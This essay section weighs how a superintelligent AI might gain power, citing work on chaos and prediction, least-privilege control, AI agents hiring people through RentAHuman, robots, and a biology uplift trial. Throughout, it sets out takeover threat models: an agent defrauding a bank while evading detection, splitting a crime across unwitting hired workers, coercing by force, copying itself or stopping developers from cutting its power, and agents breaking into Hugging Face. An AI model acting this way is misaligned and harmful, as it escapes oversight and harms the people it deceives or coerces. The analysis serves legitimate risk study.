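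A physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the size of a picture is a poor guide to how much useful information it contains. An expensive camera with its lens cap on produces a large file that contains no information about the room. The first few frames of a video of the apple would be very informative, because a superintelligence might infer from them that objects exist, that they move in three dimensions and that the apple is speeding up at a steady rate. But the twenty-first frame would add almost nothing to the first twenty.

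The frames also fit many theories besides Newton's. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Two apples falling side by side would seem to count against the idea that masses attract each other, since they would fall straight down and not towards each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it.

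Detecting a pull this weak requires removing everything else that might move the objects. Henry Cavendish did this in the 1790s with a delicate balance, a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out draughts. Astronomers tested Einstein's theory against Newton's by photographing stars near the sun during an eclipse and looking for a shift of about a two-thousandth of a degree. A webcam pointed at an apple won't collect such data by accident. titotal's article also shows a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither theory of gravity, so nobody could have found the right one by studying the pictures.

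A weaker argument of titotal's is that a superintelligence would reject Newton's theory as too complicated, because it requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple. But Yudkowsky measures a theory's simplicity by the length of its description, and saying that something is very heavy adds few symbols. The spaceship could even help Yudkowsky's case. Einstein developed general relativity partly from the observation that a person in a closed room can't easily tell gravity from acceleration, so a very good physicist might well think of general relativity after seeing an apple fall.

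Thinking of a theory is much easier than knowing it is true, though, and the two writers may disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims only that the agent would be considering general relativity. titotal takes him to mean that the agent would think it fairly likely, and argues that what matters is whether the agent could use what it had learned. If a thousand theories fit the frames equally well and a machine would work under only one of them, an agent with one chance to build the machine would probably fail. Even the geniuses in the story need more data. After years of studying the first picture, they still have two rival theories. The second picture rules out one, and the third forces a major revision of the other. Once the humans have internet access, they also learn from the senders' experiments.

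A real AI system would start with far more than three frames, as titotal acknowledges. It could read about centuries of experiments, including Cavendish's, and might draw conclusions from them that nobody else has drawn. People have underestimated this kind of inference before. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever know what the stars were made of. About 25 years later, scientists began to work out their composition from starlight, in which each chemical element leaves its own pattern of dark lines. But they could interpret the lines only because they had heated the same elements in a laboratory and recorded the patterns.

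An agent that only reasons should therefore do best where people have already made the relevant measurements. A commenter in the forum discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* pointed out that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may take a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. A smarter designer could perhaps shorten the testing by making fewer mistakes, but nobody would know the vaccine was safe until people had taken it. An agent that hoped to use unknown laws of nature, as a strongly uncontainable one might, would probably need experiments too.

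### Pinball and prediction

Even an agent that knew every law of nature couldn't predict everything. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for AI Impacts, describes a pinball whose path nobody can predict beyond 12 bounces. Heninger imagines the ball bouncing among three round bumpers of radius *R* on a flat, frictionless table, with gaps at least *L* wide between the bumpers.

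Consider two possible paths for the ball, side by side and a tiny distance *d* apart. They meet the bumper at slightly different points on its curve, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. When they reach the next bumper, the distance between them has grown to at least

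(2*L*/*R*) × *d*.

With a radius of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An error one billionth of the width that matters grows to that full width within 13 bounces, because 5¹³ is about 1.2 billion. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces, because 5⁴ is 625. More computing power doesn't help, because the error comes from the measurement. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also limits how precise the measurement can be. Measuring the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom makes its speed less certain, and that error grows in the same way.

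Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic, and the weather is the standard example. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) puts the useful limit of weather simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages do better. Some things about chaotic systems are still predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but we can estimate how many days it will rain. A superintelligent agent might also find patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, however, even the averages change unpredictably.

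Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether this makes a whole person's behaviour unpredictable. If it does, an agent couldn't write out a year of conversations in advance and know where they would lead. But the machines that have steered or persuaded people in experiments did so without planning that far ahead. In the game with two squares, for example, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary reacted to each choice.

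### Correcting course

Heninger concludes that anyone who can't predict a system can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Forum commenters replied that his own example, pinball, contradicts this. He describes how expert players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to them. They rarely let it bounce among the bumpers, so they don't need to predict where it would go. One commenter repeated a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

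Frequent correction can also make up for poor prediction. Suppose a player can measure the ball's position only to within a tenth of a millimetre. If she sets it going and leaves it alone, the error grows past 2 cm in four bounces. If she can measure it again after each bounce and move it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the planned path, the error never gets much above half a millimetre, however long she plays. She does far better than someone who measured the starting position to the width of an atom but made no corrections. Another commenter in the discussion gives the example of fusion reactors. The hot gas inside one is extremely chaotic, but fast and fairly simple control systems keep it in place.

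A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* agreed that people can steer chaotic systems, but "only with ongoing intervention". If the controller loses contact with the system, it soon stops doing what she wanted. Other people may also work against her. If they can react faster than she can, they may undo her work even if they are much less intelligent, and if they make some choices at random, she can't foresee those choices.

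Chaos therefore limits an agent most when it has the least access to the world. An agent that only computes and gives one answer can't correct anything afterwards. It can still be useful or dangerous, because many plans don't depend on predicting chaotic events. An architect can design a house that stays dry without knowing next year's weather. But a plan to control a country for ten years would have to work despite many events that nobody could foresee. An agent that talks to the country's leaders every day could revise the plan, and one with network access could see the results of its actions and respond within seconds.

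If an agent had to keep intervening to maintain its influence over people, cutting off contact might weaken that influence. A commenter suggested that a retreat in the countryside might then be enough to clear a person's head. Persuasion experiments offer some support, since the effect of one conversation with an AI had mostly faded after ten months. But people who rely on the agent's advice for their work may find it hard to cut off contact, and the agent may have got what it wanted before they do.

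### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that arguments about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not do. On this view, what an AI system can reach and change matters more than how clever it is.

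Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to grow indefinitely. They describe a chain from greater capability to greater power to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it harmless aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining power. They recommend monitoring, automatic shut-offs and the security principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs for its job. For example, a bookkeeping system might be able to read invoices and draft payments but not send them. However intelligent it was, it couldn't pay itself unless it persuaded the person who approves payments or found a flaw in the software.

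Those exceptions are the weak point of the argument. Intelligence is different from power but can help an agent get it, and the dispute is about how easily. A commenter in the pinball discussion made a point similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's, arguing that a superintelligence that could only play legal moves in Go would lose to an average player who started with enough extra stones. Another commenter replied that in real life people are giving the machines as many stones as they can.

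*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, develops this reply. It argues that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve a system. A doctor who asks for advice hasn't given the machine control of the hospital, so this is evidence for the spread of conversation with AI more than of direct action by it, though conversation also gives an AI a way to influence what people do.

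AI Futures Project also doubts that ordinary security would hold against a superintelligent opponent. A good password protects people from common criminals but not from a national intelligence service that targets them. Agencies that expect such an enemy still use passwords, but they also work hard to make sure their own staff are loyal. The group regards control as valuable while systems are near the human level, mainly because it gives people time to find something better.

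There is already evidence that agents without bodies can reach real systems their developers meant to keep them away from. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* the following month.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that intelligence is a single quantity on which machines could far surpass people. They say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. AI Futures Project answers with a joke from an earlier paper, that the same reasoning would show no machine could be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a long thin snake might count as larger or smaller than a person, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than both. This is a fair reply to the complaint about definitions, but it doesn't show that a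 much more intelligent machine would beat a person helped by an equally good machine.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will never do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, which makes the disagreement easier to test. They think chance limits performance on both tasks and people are already close to that limit. AI Futures Project agrees that there must be some limit but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. Forecasting has improved repeatedly since the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to measure it in the 1980s, and at each stage someone could have mistaken the best forecasters of the day for the best possible.

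In the persuasion experiments of 2026, AI beat professionals at changing opinions and raising small donations, but nobody acted against their own serious interests, so the experiments don't settle the matter. They do count against another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that the slowness of human thought is irrelevant in most areas. The AI's lead over trained debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its speed and the length of its replies, so speed, length or both gave it an advantage in ordinary conversation.

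### Mistakes along the way

A superintelligent agent would have to learn how the world responds to it, and it would make mistakes along the way. If people noticed the mistakes, they could stop the agent before it became dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that has to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

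In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor add that learning from the world is slow. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because mistakes on the road can kill people, so developers had to expand their tests gradually. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy may also require experiments on people, and societies will limit how much anyone can speed these up.

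AI Futures Project replies that the number of mistakes depends on how much a learner gets from each experience. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take the decades that self-driving cars needed. This comparison somewhat understates how much learning teenagers need, since they have already spent about 16 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. But an AI system could also bring much earlier learning to a new task. ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, from which a more efficient learner might learn much about people without running any experiments.

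An agent that can learn from fewer attempts is less likely to be caught. If it needs 50 attempts on real people to learn how to defraud a bank, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, it has only about an 8% chance of finishing its training undetected. If it needs only five attempts, the chance rises to 77%. Practising on a model of the bank's staff might further reduce the number of attempts it needs on real people.

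The protection also depends on people recognising when a mistake is a sign of deception. If a bookkeeping system sends money to the wrong account, the company may assume it is an ordinary software error and correct it without investigating further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect detection to improve along with AI, since developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception. Better detection would help most with mistakes people can recover from. An agent that tried to take over a power grid and failed might reveal its aims to everyone but could still leave a city without electricity.

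## What threats does a body or physical action add?

Good judgement protects people only when the outcome depends on what they decide. An agent that can use force can take things without their consent, and an attack that cuts off a city's electricity harms people without changing anyone's mind. An agent might also learn things by acting physically that it can't work out by reasoning, and people might judge it differently when it is in the room with them.

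### When refusing no longer helps

Suppose an agent demands 30 from a shopkeeper who has 100. If the agent can only talk, she can guarantee herself 100 by refusing. If it can also destroy 80 of what she has, refusing guarantees her only 20. Paying leaves her with 70, provided the agent keeps its word, so she does better to pay if she thinks the chance of an attack is above 37.5%. She can therefore lose 30 even if she reasons perfectly. The agent has lowered what she can guarantee herself, though it hasn't exploited her in the strict sense, since she keeps more than 20.

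A public commitment never to pay might protect her, much as a commitment helped the judge against the prosecutor. If attacking has some downside for the agent and it gains only from payments, it has little reason to attack someone who will never pay, unless it wants to frighten others. But the commitment doesn't help if the agent wants her goods, because it can take them.

An agent can use force without a body, since emptying a bank account over a network overrides the owner's refusal just as a burglary does. But physical force reaches things that no network does, such as cash in a safe, a computer kept offline, and people's bodies. It could also protect the agent by stopping developers who distrust it from pulling out its power cable.

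### The objection that it has no hands

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*, and on its website, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, that an AI with internet access could do whatever a remote worker or hacker can do. They are responding to people who doubt the danger, who often say that an AI is only a program and has no hands. In their view, the AI could get people to act for it by paying, tricking, blackmailing or simply asking them, as some crime bosses have done from prison. It could take over robots, or companies might put it in charge of them. It might not need robots at all if it had a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

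Their examples are weaker than the argument. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, though the model hadn't tried to recruit them. But complaining about a lost product takes very little effort. In another case, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. That shows people will act on false information from a machine, but turning up for a parade is very different from working under a machine's direction. The crime bosses also had gangs who already feared or trusted them.

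This table shows how the possible ways of acting differ in what they require. Its entries are rough judgements about present conditions, except for the price of hired labour.

| Way to act | Speed | Cost | Visibility | Human consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading people | Minutes to years | Little beyond computation | Low if few people are involved | Needed, though deception can win it |
| Paying people | Hours or days | Median of $25 a worker on one website | Advertisements, messages and payments leave records | Needed for the task, but workers may not know its purpose |
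| Taking over existing machines | Seconds once inside, but getting in may take much longer | Mostly computation | May look like a fault at first | Not needed, though people can often switch the machine off |
| Owning robots | Years to build a large fleet | High, including factories and repairs | Hard to hide | Not needed for each action, but people still build and maintain the robots |

### People for hire

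The claim that an AI could pay people is the easiest part of the reply to test. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened to let AI agents hire people. An agent can post a job, choose a worker and arrange payment through software, without using the website as a person would. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the platform's own count. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* lists advertisements for counting pigeons at $30 an hour and delivering sweets at $75 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more.

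*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 jobs posted on the site in its first weeks. About a third came through channels meant for software. Some accounts posted several jobs less than a minute apart, which suggests automation, though a person could still have been giving the orders. Workers had almost no way to tell whether they were dealing with software, because the site described the employer as "human" in 300 of the 303 jobs, including every one that software had posted.

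Some of the jobs were plainly abusive, such as opening email accounts in bulk or impersonating a software engineer in job interviews. One advertisement asked workers to find and approach a named person in San Francisco. Criminals don't need AI for this. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30% of jobs on an ordinary freelance website involved abuse. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, and the researchers judged only one of the 52 harmless. A cleverer employer could avoid such rules by rewording its advertisements.

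The site was much better at attracting workers than at getting work done. The jobs had places for 12,049 workers, but employers filled only 0.8% of them according to one figure in the paper, or about 2.4% according to a count elsewhere in it. Only 14 jobs required someone to be at a particular location. One of the researchers applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. So an agent can already hire people cheaply, but the site's early record doesn't show that an agent could run a large operation this way.

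People can refuse a job, but refusal is a weak safeguard if they don't know what the job is for. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, compares an AI agent that hires people to the planner in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only what they need to know. Suppose a crime takes six errands that look innocent separately. A worker who saw the whole plan would almost certainly report it. If six workers each see only one errand, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, there is about a 53% chance that nobody does. But dividing the work also makes the plan less reliable. If each worker has an independent 80% chance of completing their errand, all six succeed on the first attempt only about 26% of the time. The agent could hire replacements, but each replacement is another person who might report it.

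Krook adds that the law may not deter anyone in this arrangement. A worker who doesn't know about the crime lacks criminal intent, as does software, and the agent's user may never have asked for anything illegal. He proposes making users and workers liable for risks that are common knowledge. That would give workers a reason to ask questions, but it would also place some of the liability on people who earn a few dollars an errand.

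An agent doesn't always need to pay people to act for it. In 2021 a young man with a mental illness told a companion chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen, and the chatbot called this "very wise". When he doubted he could do it, the chatbot assured him that he could. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. The man had brought the idea to the chatbot, so it did not have to recruit him. An agent in contact with millions of people might look for those who already want to do what it needs.

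### Taking over machines and building robots

An agent that controls a machine can act physically without relying on people, who might refuse or call the police. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for robot safety, write that digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands". That is nearly true of today's chatbots, but software already controls many pumps, vehicles and factory arms. An agent that broke into their controls could use them without anyone's agreement. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents broke into a company's computers, but those computers couldn't move anything. Existing machines can also do only what they were built for, so a hijacked pump could flood a building but couldn't repair a server.

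A general-purpose robot would be far more useful, but people disagree about how close such robots are. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, debates the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Both accept that companies now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that these aren't very useful. Cotra, like Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks the main obstacle is the software that controls them. If she is right, a superintelligent agent could make much better use of robots that already exist.

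Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force, and a human hand has far better touch sensors than a robot's. He also stresses that a prototype might run for an hour or two on one charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If each robot breaks down after a week's work and repairing it takes another robot a day, the fleet spends a seventh of its working time on repairs. If each repair takes a week, repairs take up all of that time.

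They disagree less about manufacturing than it seems. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. Lee guesses it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million robots or more. They disagree about whether today's robots are good enough for that growth to have started. Lee has seen promising machines stall before. Six years before the debate, he wrote that a company's pavement delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots are still uncommon.

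Cotra and Lee were forecasting what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power stations to maintain themselves and grow in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median guess is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

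Cotra also raises an easier milestone, in which people wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything people can, but he doubts people would put up with it. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview, describes a similar step, with superintelligences coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Cotra suggests such an arrangement might need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because small tasks that robots can't do are scattered across the world and somebody has to be at each site, such as a mine in Chile.

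### Learning from experiments

Robots could also help an agent find out how the world works. Suppose an agent has a thousand designs for a new material and knows that one will work, but can't tell which by reasoning. If each test takes a week, one laboratory bench would need about ten years to try half of them, while a thousand benches could try them all in a week. More machinery wouldn't shorten that week if the material takes that long to set. Better reasoning would reduce the number of designs worth testing.

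In an automated laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out and instruments send back the results. An agent that controlled one could run a long series of experiments without persuading anybody to help. The machines handle routine steps well, such as moving measured amounts of liquid between standard plates, but have more trouble with unexpected problems. Lee makes the same point about chip factories, where he expects that most routine work is already automated but people still have to repair the machines. Much of what those people know isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that AI systems could acquire this knowledge in training, or by trial and error.

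An agent can also pay people to observe things for it. One account on RentAHuman offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with their location recorded. Another posted seven jobs in which workers had to call a public library and send their findings to a web address, where software apparently collected them. Simple observations like these cost only a few dollars and take little skill. Experiments that require skilled manual work would probably be harder to arrange.

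In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make up for a beginner's lack of laboratory skill. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models lacked the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked.

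The main test was a sequence of three tasks representing the essential steps of making a virus. Four people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, who had no language models (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The data are compatible with the language-model group having a success rate anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high.

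Some results suggested a modest benefit. In growing cells, one of the three tasks, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. In an analysis they designed after seeing the results, the researchers estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

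The models' help fell short for more than one reason. They gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA fragments and chemicals. A more capable system might well correct those errors, but manual skill may be harder to teach in words. The groups with and without models both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to do something. Over the weeks, people with models thought less of the models' help, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

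This trial is the closest test of the claim that a superintelligent agent would need only a couple of assistants and a biology laboratory, but the match is loose. The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable result for 2026 models seems to have appeared. An agent might also hire trained technicians rather than beginners. Beginners in the trial had to know what to ask, while an agent watching through a worker's head-mounted camera could notice a mistake and interrupt. Still, the result is good evidence that a model's ability to answer a biology question doesn't automatically give its user the skill to apply the answer.

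### In the same room

People may also use different heuristics when a machine is physically present. In Robinette and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), a robot led volunteers to a room, and the researchers then filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that most of the 42 volunteers were students and that a hidden researcher steered the robot, which was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot". Before the smoke appeared, some volunteers had seen the robot go into the wrong room and drive in circles. Others had seen it stop, and an experimenter had told them it was broken.

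When the smoke alarm went off, the robot lit up and pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. The researchers expected that people who had seen it fail would leave by the marked door they had come in through, but all of them followed the robot. People began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

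In a fire, following whoever seems to be in charge is often a good rule. In this experiment, the robot's signs of authority were a label, some lights and a pair of white arms, which anyone could copy. Time pressure probably also mattered, because people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But the experiment didn't compare the robot with a loudspeaker or a phone message, so it can't show that the robot's body made the difference. Some volunteers may also have guessed that the university wouldn't let them come to harm. In a talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) still concluded that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't, but he was one of the original researchers, so this isn't an independent replication.

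Other experiments have isolated physical presence. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, reviewed 33 experimental works and found that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen. People responded no differently to a real robot on a screen than to an animated character on a screen. This suggests that a machine's presence in the room affects people more than whether it has a body. Li compared the direction of the results rather than combining their sizes, so the review can't be used to estimate how large the effect is. In one experiment, *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, people moved books with a humanoid robot. They greeted and cooperated with the robot whether it was present or on live video, but were more likely to carry out an unusual request when it was present.

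If presence matters more than a body, an agent might be able to fake presence. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) considers glasses that add computer-generated sights and sounds to the wearer's surroundings. In Rosenberg's example, a man who wants a new car sits in a coffee house wearing such glasses. While he looks away, the system places an artificial couple at the next table, who start chatting. Sensors in the glasses track his gaze, pupils and expression. When he seems interested in what the couple say about their car's engine, they talk more about engines. Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, which measures the temperature, adjusts the heating and measures again.

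A system like this could fake many of the cues people use to check a claim. The couple look like strangers with nothing to gain, so their opinion seems independent. The glasses could brighten some shelves in a shop or hide a street behind a virtual fence. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered people partly because it controlled what they saw in a small game, and glasses worn all day could extend that control to ordinary life.

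Rosenberg argues that such devices could manipulate people, but he reports no experiment in which they did. The illusion is also fragile. He points out that a dim room seems perfectly real until someone's leg passes through a table, and that a delay of 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch can spoil the effect. People could therefore check what is real by touching things or taking the glasses off, though few would touch a stranger to check. His proposed rules would make artificial objects look different from real ones and forbid systems from adjusting their persuasion to a person's reactions. These rules could restrain advertisers, but an agent that had hacked into the glasses would ignore them.

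### The drawbacks of having a body

A body can also be a weakness. People can see a robot, locate it, and lock it in or break it. A robot needs charging and spare parts, and building another takes time and materials. Software can copy itself to another computer in minutes if it has access and the computer is powerful enough, so deleting one copy may achieve little. An agent that wanted to avoid attention would therefore have good reason not to build an army of robots.

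Software depends on physical equipment, however. Computers have owners and locations, and the largest AI systems need a lot of specialised hardware, which limits where their copies can run. Visibility also doesn't help if nobody is alarmed by what they see. If a company put an AI in charge of its warehouse robots, as Yudkowsky and Soares think companies might, everyone could watch the robots work and have no reason to switch them off.

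Many of the dangers require no body or physical help. An agent could steal money from an online account, blackmail someone with their own messages or talk an employee into revealing a password. It might need only a pair of smart glasses to make a stranger seem present to the wearer. An agent would need some physical means to photograph a building, deliver a package or carry out most experiments, but a person it hired or deceived could do these things, or even commit violence, on its behalf. In these cases, owning a robot would mainly make the agent less dependent on people who might refuse, fail or report it.

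An agent needs machinery it controls when nobody will cooperate, when it must act faster than any person could, or when it wants to survive without humanity. An article in Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, points out that few if any robots can mend overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. As long as that is true, an agent that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this dependence to last. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that human help with building a power station or designing an experiment would only slow a superintelligence down.

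A reader of Lee's newsletter proposed banning robots that can do such work, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. This would mean giving up much useful labour, and every country with the necessary factories would have to agree. A ban on humanoid robots also might not be enough. Cotra thinks a superintelligent system might direct people and existing robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves, which the ban wouldn't cover. Nobody has built such machines, and Lee thinks they might take decades to develop.
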